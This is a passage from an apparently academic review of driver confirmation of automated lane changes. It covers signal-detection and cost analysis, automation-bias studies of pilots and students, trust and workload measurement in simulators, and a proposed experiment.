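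Separate questions would help distinguish trust in the car from comfort. George and colleagues asked drivers to rate from 1 to 10 whether they had enough control, whether they felt safe, and whether they trusted the car. Kaufman and colleagues likewise separated confidence in the car's driving from the wish to take control. If confirmation raised only the control and safety ratings, it would have made drivers more comfortable without changing how much they trusted the car.

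A more demanding test would have drivers use confirmation for a while and then switch to a car that changes lane without asking. Drivers should accept the switch if they had come to trust the car's judgement, but object if they had mainly liked being able to refuse. The Tsukuba experiment came close to this, although the order of the designs varied. The 11 drivers who approved the lane change only when the car asked seem to have valued the choice itself, unless they wanted more time or pressed the wrong button.

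Comfort is still useful because it could lead hesitant drivers to try a feature that works well, and they might then learn what the car can do. Being engaged in the process can improve drivers' understanding of the system, as Muslim and colleagues point out in their 2022 paper, whereas inappropriate trust can affect their ability to notice that it is performing badly. The best outcome of confirmation might therefore be a driver who is comfortable using the car but still somewhat suspicious of it, although this would look like a disappointing result if measured by a single trust score.

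The difference also matters if a carmaker sees high trust scores and stops asking drivers to confirm lane changes. Most drivers would accept the new version if the scores reflected confidence in the car's judgement. But if drivers gave high scores because they were comfortable knowing they could refuse, the new version would take away the reason for those scores.

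## When the driver's answer improves the decision and when it worsens it

A driver who can stop bad lane changes can also block good ones. This may be what the Tongji experiment meant by "two-sided effects". Whether the driver's answers help on balance depends on how often the car is wrong, how well the driver can tell when it is wrong, and how serious each mistake is.

### Four outcomes

In signal detection theory, a yes-or-no answer has one of four possible outcomes. The table uses invented figures for 1,000 proposed lane changes, of which 950 are good. The driver approves 90% of the good ones and 40% of the bad ones.

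| | Driver approves | Driver refuses or doesn't answer |
|---|---|---|
| Good lane change | Hit: 855 | Miss: 95 |
| Bad lane change | False alarm: 20 | Correct rejection: 30 |

A false alarm here means agreeing to a bad lane change, although the name suggests the opposite.

The *d′* used earlier measures the driver's sensitivity, the ability to tell good lane changes from bad ones. If *h* is the share of good lane changes the driver approves and *f* the share of bad ones, *d′* is *z*(*h*) − *z*(*f*), which comes to 1.53 in this example. Bias is the driver's leaning towards yes or no whatever the traffic, and its usual measure is

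*c* = −½ [*z*(*h*) + *z*(*f*)]

Here *c* is −0.51, and a negative value means the driver leans towards saying yes. A driver who can't see well in the rain loses sensitivity, while one who is late for work may judge the traffic as well as ever but say yes more readily.

A driver can improve the decision by refusing a safe lane change, for example when they plan to leave at the next exit and the car may not have that information. A "good" lane change therefore has to be both safe and useful to the driver.

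### The break-even point

Suppose that without confirmation the car carries out every proposal at once. Let *p* be the share of proposals that are good, *B* the cost of a bad lane change, and *M* the cost of missing a good one. The average cost per proposal is

- without confirmation: (1 − *p*)*B*
- with confirmation: (1 − *p*)*fB* + *p*(1 − *h*)*M*

Confirmation lowers the cost when

(1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)*B* > *p*(1 − *h*)*M*

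The left side is the cost of the bad lane changes that the driver stops, and the right side is the cost of the good ones that the driver refuses. Rearranging gives

*B*/*M* > *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *h*)/(1 − *f*)

The fraction *p*/(1 − *p*) is the odds that a proposal is good, which depend on the software. The other fraction depends on the driver. In the invented example, the odds are 19 to 1, and the driver refuses 10% of good proposals and 60% of bad ones, so the driver's fraction is 0.10/0.60, or one sixth. Confirmation cuts bad lane changes from 5% of proposals to 2%, but the driver also refuses good lane changes in 9.5% of proposals. Confirmation therefore improves decisions overall only if a bad lane change is more than about 3.2 times as harmful as a missed good one. If the driver refused proposals at random, the driver's fraction would be 1, and a bad lane change would have to be more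 than 19 times as harmful.

The better the software, the harder it is for the same driver to improve on it:

| Share of proposals that are good | Bad changes stopped per 10,000 proposals | Good changes refused per 10,000 proposals | Confirmation pays if a bad change costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 600 | 900 | 1.5 missed ones |
| 95% | 300 | 950 | 3.2 missed ones |
| 99% | 60 | 990 | 16.5 missed ones |
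| 99.9% | 6 | 999 | 167 missed ones |

If missing a lane change means two minutes stuck behind a lorry, a ratio of 3.2 is equivalent to a delay of about six minutes, and 167 to about five and a half hours. A collision is far worse than either delay, but most bad lane changes probably only make another driver brake. Suppose one in 1,000 ended in a crash, and a crash were as bad as losing 10,000 hours. The average bad lane change would then be as bad as losing ten hours. Confirmation would still be worthwhile at 99.9%, but not at 99.99%, where the break-even point is about 55 hours.

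The table also assumes the driver is equally watchful in every row. A driver who gets one bad proposal in 1,000 will probably check less carefully than one who gets one in ten, so the bottom row may make confirmation look better than it is.

### Delay and automatic agreement

Each request also takes some of the driver's time and attention, whatever the answer. If that costs *D*, the condition becomes

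(1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)*B* > *p*(1 − *h*)*M* + *D*

If *p* is 95% and each request is a twentieth as bad as a missed lane change, the break-even ratio rises from 3.2 to 4.8.

When drivers agree out of habit, the burden of asking, *D*, matters more. Suppose the driver says yes without checking on half of the requests and answers the rest as before. The driver then stops half as many bad lane changes and refuses half as many good ones, so without *D* the break-even ratio would still be 3.2. But the car still asks every time, so *D* stays the same and the ratio including it rises to 6.5. If the driver agrees automatically nine times in ten, it rises to nearly 20.

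Some readiness to agree is sensible. To minimise expected harm, a driver should approve a lane change when what they see is at least (1 − *p*)*B*/(*pM*) times as likely with a good proposal as with a bad one, where *p* is the share of proposals that are good, *B* is the harm from a bad lane change and *M* is the harm from missing a good one. If *B* is 100 times *M*, this threshold is 5.3 when 95% of proposals are good and 0.1 when 99.9% are. At 99.9%, the driver should therefore approve unless there is strong evidence of danger, which makes a driver who follows this rule hard to distinguish from one who has stopped checking.

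Delay does more harm if the gap closes while the driver is deciding and the car doesn't check it again. In the example with 95% good proposals, confirmation stops 300 bad lane changes in 10,000 proposals, and the driver approves 8,550 good ones. If more than 3.5% of those approved lane changes turned bad during the wait, confirmation would cause more bad lane changes than it prevented. This ignores bad gaps that improve in the meantime. The second check described earlier, which the car makes after the driver approves, would remove most of this problem.

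### People who follow a computer against their own instruments

The analysis so far depends on *h* and *f*, and no published experiment on lane-change confirmation reports both. The closest evidence comes from studies of automation bias.

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who did a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended responses. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives detailed results for what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching four gauges and a map, and pressed buttons when a gauge went into the red or the plane passed a marker. Half had the computer's help, and the researchers had told them that the computer could be wrong but that the gauges and map never were. Across 100 events, the computer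 was right 88 times, failed to announce an event 6 times, and recommended the wrong response 6 times.

| Average number of correct responses | With the computer | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Computer right (88 events) | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Computer silent (6 events) | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Computer wrong (6 events) | 2.1 | 6.0 (by subtraction) |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students followed an average of 3.92 of the 6 wrong recommendations, or 65%, although instruments on the same screen contradicted them. Almost a quarter followed all six. Students without the computer did better on the events where it failed, a result Skitka and colleagues stressed. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the results as an alarming sign for cockpit design. Over all 100 events, however, students with the computer gave five more correct responses, because it was usually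 right and they usually followed it. If they had relied on it just as heavily, it would have had to fail on about one event in five before they were better off without it.

The students responded correctly to 94% of the right recommendations and followed 65% of the wrong ones. If 95% of proposals are good, these rates give a break-even ratio of 3.1, almost the same as for the invented driver, who stops more bad lane changes but also refuses more good ones. The comparison is loose because the students were carrying out instructions, not approving a manoeuvre, and some responses counted as missed may only have been slow.

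Students who felt more strongly that the computer had taken over responsibility followed more of its wrong recommendations (a correlation of 0.66). The more often students thought the computer was wrong, the fewer wrong recommendations they followed (−0.44). Skitka describes the second correlation backwards, as if the students who considered the computer most reliable had made the fewest errors. Both correlations suggest that drivers are more likely to approve a bad lane change if they think checking the lane is the car's job.

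### Pilots who had to consent

Aviation has a closer equivalent of confirmation called management by consent, in which the automation needs the pilot's agreement before it acts. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight descents while responding to a series of clearances (instructions from air traffic control). Each descent contained a different conflict that should have made the pilot refuse or step in.

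*Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999) distinguishes two kinds of conflict. In a goal conflict, the instruction is wrong, such as a clearance to "descend" to an altitude above the plane's current one. In an implementation conflict, the instruction is fine, but the automation does more than the pilot expects, or less, or carries out the instruction in an unexpected way.

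Pilots often missed the conflicts and let the automation go ahead, especially under time pressure. They did worst on implementation conflicts, particularly when the automation did more than they expected. *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2000) gives an example. When a pilot selects a different runway, some flight computers also delete the altitude limits for the approach, on the assumption that the plane will now land from the other direction. Pilots often miss the deletion because they check the displays mainly to confirm what they expect.

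A driver could make the same mistake by checking the gap in the next lane and approving the move without expecting the car to accelerate hard once it gets there. Drivers who answer yes to "Change lane?" have judged only the part of the manoeuvre they expect.

Olson also reports that nearly 25% of the pilots who opened the display page with the information they needed still missed the error, because the page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers. Pilots with 600 to 1,500 hours in the aircraft were the least likely to notice inappropriate behaviour by the system that handled the clearances. Olson suggests that they had forgotten some of their training and had not yet flown enough to make up for it. The same might be true of drivers who have used automated lane changes for a few months, although nobody seems to have tested this.

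These details come from Olson's (1999) doctoral thesis, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, which Sarter supervised and which probably describes the same experiment. In the thesis, poor detection was associated with high trust in air traffic control, which is easy to understand, but also with low trust in the automation, which seems to contradict the students' results. Pilots who distrusted the automation may also have paid less attention to its displays, but that is a guess.

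The results from pilots are good evidence that requiring consent doesn't guarantee an informed decision, even among professionals. They provide little evidence about refusals of good proposals, because the reported results concern only bad proposals that pilots accepted.

### Answers to a car's suggestions

Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, a group mainly at Tsinghua University and separate from the Tongji researchers, modelled how people answer a car that suggests overtaking, taking a different route or avoiding a collision. They asked 315 people to rate every combination of suggestion and answer from −10 to 10, taking account of safety and time saved, on the assumption that the car was always right. The value of an answer to a less reliable car is then

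*p* × (rating if the car is right) + (1 − *p*) × (rating if it is wrong)

"Optimal perceived gain" is the highest total a person could reach, and "actual achieved gain" is the total for the answers they gave. The researchers use the difference to measure decision quality.

The printed ratings are 0.55 for overtaking against the car's advice and −2.74 for staying behind when the car advised overtaking. This is odd, because the participants had read that ignoring a warning not to overtake could cause an accident. The labels are probably reversed. If so, participants rated a wrongly made overtaking manoeuvre as about 2.1 times as bad as a missed one. That is below the 3.2 needed in the example with 95% good proposals, so by the drivers' own ratings confirmation wouldn't be worthwhile there. But people don't use a 21-point scale that precisely, and a crash is surely more than twice as bad as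 a delay.

A more serious problem with the measure is that when the car is 90% accurate, the ratings make agreeing with it the best answer in all three tasks. A person who always agreed would get a perfect score even though the car was wrong one time in ten. The score therefore can't show whether drivers catch the car's mistakes, which is the main reason to ask them.

In one experiment, 54 people watched simulated drives on a monitor and answered with a keyboard. A voice told them that the car was 60%, 90% or 99% accurate. They followed its suggestions more often when the stated accuracy was higher, but always at a rate below that accuracy. They probably couldn't tell which suggestions were wrong. If so, their caution made them miss good manoeuvres and stopped bad ones only by luck. When the car is 95% accurate, refusing at random improves the outcome only if a bad manoeuvre does more than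 19 times as much harm as missing a good one.

With no time limit, people took 3.5 seconds on average to decide and scored 15.4% below the optimum. In another experiment, 54 people had limited time to answer. They scored 24.4% below the optimum with 2.5 seconds, 38.4% below with 1.5 seconds and 48.8% below with half a second. One participant said, "I have no time to think but to press what I hear."

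With less time, people agreed with the car more often in the collision task, but in the overtaking task they more often chose to stay behind. Time pressure during a lane change may therefore lower both *f* and *h*, with the driver refusing more proposals of both kinds. The six-second limit at Tsukuba is well above the 3.5 seconds people needed here, but these participants were already watching the screen, and a driver who looks up from a phone may need longer.

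### Asking only when the car is unsure

A car could make lane changes on its own when its confidence is high and ask the driver only when it is low. Feng (2026), in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, states the general rule that a question is worth asking only if its expected benefit to the driving decision outweighs the attention and time it takes.

Suppose the car marks 100 of the 1,000 hypothetical proposals as doubtful, including 40 of the 50 bad ones, and the driver is as good at judging proposals as before.

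| What the car does | Questions | Bad changes made | Good changes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Asks every time | 1,000 | 20 | 95 |
| Asks about the 100 doubtful proposals | 100 | 26 | 6 |
| Drops the doubtful proposals without asking | 0 | 10 | 60 |

Asking only about doubtful proposals lets through six more bad lane changes than asking every time, but it keeps 89 more good ones and requires 900 fewer questions. A car that drops its doubtful proposals without asking makes fewer bad lane changes and loses fewer good ones than a car that always asks. This is because the car in this invented example is better than the driver at spotting bad proposals, which a real car may not be.

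Staying in the lane is usually an option, and it limits when asking makes sense. Asking is better than going ahead under the break-even condition above. It is better than staying put when

*B*/*M* < *p*/(1 − *p*) × *h*/*f*

If a bad lane change is 100 times as harmful as a missed one, asking the example driver improves the decision only when the car's estimated probability that the change is safe is between about 97.8% and 99.8%. Below that range, the car should stay in its lane because the driver would approve too many bad lane changes. Above it, the car should change lanes without asking. Asking is therefore useful only for lane changes already estimated to be fairly safe, unless the lane is ending and staying in it is also dangerous.

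Requesting confirmation only when the system is uncertain has a serious weakness, because the system can be confident and wrong. If it hasn't detected a motorcycle, it would change lanes without asking, even though the driver could have prevented a crash by checking the mirror. The driver's answer helps most when the driver and the system make different mistakes. If heavy rain obscures the view of both the cameras and the driver, the system may well request confirmation, but the answer will be less useful than usual.

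There is a little experimental support for interrupting people selectively. The Tsinghua researchers had eight people each complete 12 trials with three beeps before every suggestion, 12 with no beeps, and 12 with beeps only in situations where earlier participants had tended to decide badly. Scores reached 79.0% of the optimum with selective beeps, 40.5% with constant beeps and 29.0% with none. The share of correct answers was 38.4% higher with selective beeps than with none, but only 4.3% higher than with constant beeps, so most of the improvement in correctness seems to have come from beeping at all. Even that is uncertain with only eight people, and the experiment tested when to draw attention to a question, which is different from deciding whether to ask it.

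Zhang and colleagues also suggest that a car might decide by itself when it can predict that the driver will comply. This would spare drivers questions with predictable answers. However, a driver who always says yes may do so out of habit, and predictable agreement is not evidence that the next lane change is safe. The car would still need its own grounds for going ahead.

### Making drivers check

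Adding an instruction such as "Check mirror" to the request is the cheapest way to lower *f*, but it probably won't work. In another of Skitka's experiments, 144 students did the flight task alone or in pairs. The word "Verify" accompanied every computer recommendation for half of them, and it had no effect on how many wrong recommendations they followed. Neither did the presence of a second person. Training made some difference:

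| What the students learned beforehand | Wrong recommendations followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| They could check the recommendations | 3.84 |
| They must check the recommendations | 3.31 |
| People tend to rely too much on such computers, in two specific ways, and must check | 2.59 |

Only the students who were taught about the errors themselves did significantly better than the others, and they still followed 43% of the wrong recommendations. The training did not help with events the computer failed to announce. A lesson on automation bias when drivers collect the car might help for a while, but nobody knows how long the effect would last.

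Pressure to justify one's actions doesn't seem to help much either. Mosier, Skitka and Heers imposed accountability on airline pilots in a simulator and found no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable, regardless of experimental condition, were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors, but this may be because careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable. Pilots also tended to falsely remember seeing indications they had expected. Drivers may likewise sincerely but wrongly report after a near miss that the mirror was clear.

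Walch and colleagues' idea of rejecting a yes from a driver who hasn't checked the traffic would go further than an instruction. Suppose that drivers who look stop 80% of bad lane changes and drivers who don't look stop none. If 31% don't look, as among the Tsukuba drivers who confirmed, 45% of bad lane changes get through. If the rest looked too, and just as effectively, 20% would. The true gain would be smaller, because drivers who glance only to unlock the button may notice less than those who look out of caution. Looking doesn't guarantee noticing, as with the pilots who opened the right page and still missed the error.

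Some indirect evidence supports showing drivers the reason against a lane change alongside the reason for it. Skitka gave 70 students a written scenario in which a flight computer reported a fire in one engine and the gauges pointed to the other. Each student made 18 choices, and the stated reliability of the computer and the gauges varied from choice to choice. Students mostly chose whichever source was described as more reliable. On a scale from −1 (always trusting the gauges) to 1 (always trusting the computer), their average was 0.01. Another 69 students did much the same, averaging −0.01, in a scenario where a car's computer and gauges disagreed on whether the engine was overheating.

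Skitka concludes that people who follow a bad recommendation have usually failed to look at the contrary evidence, rather than looked at it and dismissed it. If that is right, a request that reads "Slow traffic ahead. Car approaching behind in the left lane. Change lane?" should lead to better answers than one that mentions only the slow traffic. But the students read about a disagreement at leisure, with the reliability of each source written down, while a driver has only a few seconds and no reliability figures.

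Such a message also can't warn the driver of anything the sensors have missed, and a car that has detected a dangerous vehicle shouldn't propose the lane change. Reasons against a lane change are therefore most useful when the proposal is marginal, such as when the change is safe but the car would soon have to move back for an exit.

### Whether having to answer keeps drivers attentive

Supporters can reply that the formula leaves out the main benefit of confirmation. Drivers who expect questions have a reason to keep watching the traffic, and may then notice other hazards. On this view, confirmation makes drivers safer even when their answers don't improve the lane-change decisions.

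Some evidence supports this. The Tsukuba drivers, for example, paid more attention to the road and mirrors with the confirmation and veto designs. According to Olson, people usually perform worst when they have too little or too much to do. An occasional question on an empty motorway could therefore help a bored driver perform better. Feng cites a test-track study in which conversation changed how sleepy drivers felt and how engaged they appeared, but it remained unclear whether they became any better at taking over.

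The flight experiments suggest that answering prompts does little to keep people alert to anything else. Students who had the computer's help had prompts to answer throughout, but they still missed 41% of the events that the computer failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. The students with help seem to have learned to wait for prompts. If drivers learn to do the same, they will look up when the car prompts them and relax when it doesn't, which is dangerous if the car has failed to detect something.

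How much of the task the person does also matters. Olson reports that when a system loaded clearances into the flight computer automatically, pilots knew less about the aircraft's current state. They were less likely to notice an instruction to "descend" to a higher altitude, and when the plane unexpectedly climbed, some tried to fix an autopilot that was working properly. Pressing a button to accept a complete plan evidently kept them less involved than entering it themselves. But Olson also cites research by Hahn and Hansman suggesting that automation can improve pilots' awareness of the wider situation by freeing them from the details. Similarly, a driver who doesn't have to steer might use the spare attention to watch the traffic.

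Any gain in attention from confirming lane changes also depends on how often the car asks. A driver who gets three requests an hour and takes six seconds to answer each one spends 18 seconds of that hour answering. For the rest of the hour, attention improves only if expecting a request keeps the driver watching the road. Drivers would expect requests even less if the car asked about only some lane changes. A carmaker that wants attentive drivers and few interruptions may therefore need another way to keep drivers attentive, such as a camera that monitors where they are looking.

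## How simulator studies measure trust and performance

Each driver in the Tsukuba experiment spent up to two hours in the laboratory and answered a single request to confirm a lane change. The rest of the session consisted of a survey, an explanation with slides, two practice drives, four test drives and a questionnaire. The 36 approvals therefore show how people respond to their first request, and responses may change after many requests. The researchers' choices at other points in the session could also have affected the results.

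### The briefing

Researchers have to tell drivers something about the car, and this affects how much the drivers trust it and where they look.

| Experiment | What drivers heard | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan | The car can drive safely by itself, and nobody will be able to take the wheel | Trust starts high, and drivers can't show distrust by taking over |
| Tsukuba | Drive safely and pay attention to the display | Few drivers miss the request, but some may watch the display instead of the mirror |
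| Delft (the motorcyclist experiment) | The automation may make mistakes that cause collisions, and drivers must step in | Drivers look out for failures |

Du and colleagues also told participants that the drives would differ in how the car presented information, and that their goal was to evaluate the experience. People who know what the researchers are comparing may look for differences they would otherwise ignore.

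Participants in the Michigan study were told not to take over, and none did. The simulator in *Under pressure*, a study of a ransomware attack and a screen failure in an automated car, let drivers take control at any time by tapping an icon, turning the wheel or pressing a pedal. Allowing drivers to take over is more realistic and gives researchers another sign of distrust. It also complicates the analysis, because a driver who takes over may never answer the confirmation request.

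### Separate groups or every version

If each driver tries only one version of the car, differences between people can obscure differences between versions. Suppose confirmation raises trust by half a standard deviation, and drivers' ratings of the two versions correlate at 0.6. An experiment with a separate group for each version needs about 128 drivers in total for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If every driver tries both versions, about 27 are enough.

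The disadvantage is that each drive can influence the next. In a study of 28 people, Qiao, Loeb and colleagues (2023), in *Drive Right*, found that time in a simulator lowered the perceived risk of automated cars and raised their perceived usefulness. If the drive with confirmation always came last, researchers might wrongly attribute this change to confirmation.

Researchers therefore vary the order, usually with a Latin square, in which each version appears once in every row and once in every column. With four versions, A to D, a quarter of the drivers follow each row:

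| First drive | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | D | C |
| B | C | A | D |
| C | D | B | A |
| D | A | C | B |

In this square, each version also comes directly after every other version exactly once. Simpler squares lack this property. For example, in the orders ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC, B comes directly after A in three of the four. Du et al. and Muslim et al. both used Latin squares but did not specify which kind.

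When each version has its own events, as in the Michigan study, varying the order of the versions doesn't separate the effect of a version from the effect of its events. A Graeco-Latin square solves this by rotating sets of events as well as versions, so that every set appears equally often with every version. Du and colleagues could have used one with the same 32 people, but they would have had to program 48 combinations of event and version instead of 12.

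Using a separate group of drivers for each version is still better if some of the car's proposals are wrong, because a driver who has seen the car make a dangerous mistake in one version will probably remember it in the next.

### What trust questions measure

A Muir-type scale, based on Muir's 1987 work on trust in machines, divides trust into several qualities. The Michigan questionnaire covered competence, responsibility, reliability over time, predictability, dependability, faith in the car's future behaviour, and overall trust. Some of these are hard to judge after a seven-minute drive, especially reliability over time, because the three events on each drive were different. People probably answered partly from the briefing or from a general impression.

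The situational trust scale for automated driving (STS-AD), published by Holthausen and colleagues in 2020, asks about one situation at a time. Drivers rate six statements:

- They trusted the automation.
- They would have performed better than the car.
- The car drove well enough for them to do something else.
- The situation was risky.
- The car made an unsafe judgement.
- The car reacted appropriately.

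The statement about unsafe judgement is ambiguous when the driver has approved the lane change, since the driver shared in that judgement. Drivers who blame themselves for a near miss may not rate the car any lower. The statement about doing something else suits a Level 3 car better than a Level 2 car. *Tactical-Level Explanation is Not Enough* cites both STS-AD and Muir's work, so the Tongji researchers may have used either.

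In *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues (2021) compared STS-AD ratings with takeover choices. Their 42 students attended three sessions, two days apart. Each session began with ten videos of an automated car, which always succeeded for half of the students and always failed for the other half. The students then watched 20 videos in which the car handled 95%, 80% or 70% of the situations correctly. Each video paused before the car acted, and the students said whether they would take over.

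Average trust ratings were higher when the car was more accurate. The students' choices did not differ significantly with accuracy, but they did depend on whether the first ten videos showed successes or failures. Ayoub and colleagues conclude that people adjusted their ratings to the car's performance. However, the averages could follow accuracy even if nobody learned how accurate the car was. If students rated every success 5.5 and every failure 2, the average would be 5.3 at 95% accuracy and 4.5 at 70%. Ratings dropped sharply after a single failure and rose again after the next success, which fits this explanation. A rating given after a lane change may therefore mostly reflect how that lane change went, and poorly predict whether the driver will check the next one.

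Measured trust also depends on when researchers ask about it. In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) asked 40 drivers eight times per drive how much they trusted the system at that moment. When the car swerved into the next lane, trust fell immediately but later recovered completely. A questionnaire at the end of the drive could have missed the drop.

Earlier studies disagreed about whether early or late failures damage trust more, and Ebinger and colleagues attribute this to when trust was measured. People who fill in a questionnaire afterwards may give too much weight to a recent failure. Adding up ratings collected during the interaction instead overstates the effect of early failures, because the total includes the slow recovery after an early failure, while the session ends before trust has fully recovered from a late one.

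In *Building Trust Profiles in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2023), 74 students rated their trust even more often, using a phone every 25 seconds. Such frequent ratings can pick up brief changes, but they also interrupt the driver and reveal that the study is about trust. The Tsukuba drivers rated each design only after all four drives, when the researchers had just reminded them how each design worked, so their ratings, like the Michigan rankings, may partly reflect the descriptions they were given. Rankings have a further weakness because drivers must put one design first even if they trust all of them equally.

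### Workload and attention

NASA-TLX, a standard workload questionnaire, covers mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. Du and colleagues averaged the six answers on a scale from 0 to 20. If requests for permission raised mental demand by three points and changed nothing else, the average would rise by only half a point. The questions also covered the whole drive, and the three short requests took up little of it.

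To measure situation awareness, researchers can freeze the simulation, blank the screens and ask drivers where the other cars were. They can also ask questions while the car keeps moving and time the answers. Freezing removes the time pressure, but a driver asked about the left lane may learn to check it next time. Live questions keep the time pressure but add a task just when the driver should be looking in the mirror. The "real-time question probes" in the Tongji experiment seem to have been live questions, so they could have affected the decisions they were meant to explain.

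Measures of where drivers look depend heavily on definitions. Muslim and colleagues measured the share of time drivers looked away from the road ahead and the mirrors, apparently counting only glances longer than three seconds. By this measure, a driver would seem fully attentive while repeatedly looking at a phone for two seconds at a time, or while staring straight ahead and never checking the mirror. To judge a lane change, researchers need to know whether the driver looked at the relevant lane in the seconds before answering.

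### The driver's decision and the car's steering

Muslim and colleagues concluded that the confirmation design produced the best driving performance, partly because its steering was smoothest. The average maximum steering angle was 0.393 in that design and 0.562 in the baseline. But the software steers once the driver approves the lane change, so the 11 drivers who approved without checking the mirror apparently got the same steering as the 25 who checked it.

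Response time has a similar problem. Muslim and colleagues measured it from the moment the car detected slow traffic to the moment it started steering towards the next lane. In the veto design, this time mostly reflected the fixed countdown, so its standard deviation was 1.2 seconds, compared with 8.4 seconds in the baseline, where drivers chose when to move. In the confirmation design, it combined the notice, the driver's thinking time and any software delay. The time from the request to the button press would have been a better measure of the driver's response.

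Positive and negative values cancelling out can't explain the short average time headways, even if the Tsukuba researchers counted headways to cars ahead as positive and to cars behind as negative. In the confirmation design, the mean was 0.47 seconds and the standard deviation was 0.63, so the average headway regardless of direction was at most about 0.8 seconds.

Time to collision, the time until two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction, would distinguish safe headways from dangerous ones. For example, a car doing 60 km/h one second behind an automated car doing 20 km/h will hit it in just over a second unless someone reacts. George and colleagues used the shortest time to collision in each trial to measure how critical an encounter was.

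Drivers who reacted more slowly to the automation's failure also tended to report feeling more in control, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Asking drivers how much control they feel is therefore no substitute for measuring what they do.

### From the simulator to the road

A simulator has absolute validity for a measure if people produce the same values in it as on the road, according to *Beyond Basics*. It has relative validity if a change, such as drinking alcohol, has the same effect in both places even though the values differ.

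A simulator can be valid for one measure but not another. *Comparing treatment effects of oral THC on simulated and on-the-road driving performance* reports an experiment with THC, the main psychoactive substance in cannabis. After a placebo, drivers' position in the lane varied by 19.6 cm on the road and 20.3 cm in the simulator. A 20 mg dose raised these to 22.1 and 23.3 cm. But drivers responded significantly faster in the simulator when the car ahead changed speed. With the placebo, they took 2.3 seconds in the simulator and 2.8 on the road. Judging a lane change depends on responding to other traffic, so similar lane-keeping results give only limited reassurance that a simulator is valid for studying lane-change decisions.

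No published study appears to have asked the same drivers to confirm a lane change in the same way both in a simulator and on the road. *Portobello* (2024) comes closest, though it involved a different manoeuvre. Thirty-two people took similar rides in a laboratory simulator and in a real car in New York. In the real car, they wore a headset that added virtual pedestrians to the view, while a researcher drove from behind a divider. When a pedestrian approached a crosswalk, participants received the prompt "Is now safe to proceed?" from a phone, and the ride continued after they pressed a button.

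Average trust was 3.52 out of 5 in the laboratory and 3.71 on the road. The data were about three times as likely if trust did not differ between the two settings as if it did. Participants felt somewhat safer in the laboratory (4.58 compared with 4.16). However, they knew that a person was driving the real car, and one said they forgot to pretend otherwise when rating trust.

Decisions were less consistent. Fourteen people decided differently in their second session, though not always because of the setting. Six who had waited correctly in the first session sent the car on earlier in the second, when they thought it was safe. Participants said that decisions mattered more on the road, but four of the six people who made mistakes at the first crossing were on the road. The headset was heavy in that setting, and the pedestrians appeared suddenly. Average trust ratings may therefore carry over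 to the road better than individual decisions. People in a stationary car at a crosswalk can also take as long as they want to decide, unlike people judging a gap in traffic.

The lack of danger in a simulator probably affects trust as well. Ebinger and colleagues made a simulated drive seem riskier with heavy rain, slight swerves and the threat of losing half the payment. Drivers trusted the car less, watched the road more and took over more often. The high-risk drive always came second, so order could have affected the result. But familiarity probably raises trust, and if so, the true effect of risk was larger than the measured one. Drivers may therefore accept lane changes in a calm simulator that they would refuse in real rain.

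Motion affects how people judge the car's driving. Participants in *Portobello* rated the car's performance 4.35 on the road and 3.42 in the laboratory, where it braked abruptly and felt unnatural. The Michigan simulator didn't move, so participants couldn't feel the lane changes. The Tsukuba simulator moved, but it couldn't fully reproduce the feel of a real car. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites advice to scale motion to about 50 to 60%, because people may underestimate speed in virtual environments.

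If people do underestimate speed in a simulator, they might approve a lane change in front of a fast car when they would refuse the same change on the road. Realistic mirrors probably matter more for this decision than a moving platform. The Tsukuba simulator showed the side views on screens of about 13 by 10 centimetres, which must have made it hard to judge how fast a car was approaching.

### A stronger test

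A better experiment would cross explanation with confirmation in four separate groups:

| | No confirmation | Confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| No reason | The car signals for six seconds, then changes lane | "Change lane?" |
| Reason | "Slow traffic ahead." The car signals for six seconds, then changes lane | "Slow traffic ahead. Change lane?" |

All participants would be given the same briefing, which would tell them that the car is Level 2, that it is usually right, and that the driver is responsible and can brake or steer at any time. The groups without confirmation would have no cancel button, because adding one would give them a veto design.

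To test how well drivers judge a car's proposals, a study has to include some wrong ones. In most of the experiments on confirmation, nearly every proposal was sensible, so a driver who always said yes looked like a good judge. At the other extreme, George and colleagues included a failure in every automated trial. A reasonable compromise is three sessions on different days, each with 20 proposals, two of them wrong. For each wrong proposal, a fast car would be approaching in the next lane, visible in the mirror but missing from the display. The first wrong proposal would come after at least ten good ones, once drivers had begun to rely on the car.

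If a bad lane change went ahead, the other driver would brake hard and sound the horn, so the mistake would have a consequence without causing a crash. If the automation always prevented the danger, drivers might learn that confirming a lane change carelessly does no harm. An error rate of 10% is far too high for a real car, and drivers would probably be more watchful in the simulator than on the road.

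The researchers would score decisions by counting how many good and how many wrong lane changes went ahead, a measure that has the same meaning in all four groups. They would record the gap in traffic when the driver answers and again when the car starts to steer. Comparing the two would show whether the software waited for a better moment or missed a good one. They would use steering smoothness only to check that the software behaved identically in every group.

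To choose the number of drivers, the researchers have to decide beforehand what difference is worth detecting. Suppose it is 15 percentage points in the share of wrong lane changes that go ahead, or about one in seven. The number of drivers needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it is roughly

15.7 × *q*(1 − *q*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)*r*] / (*m* × 0.15²)

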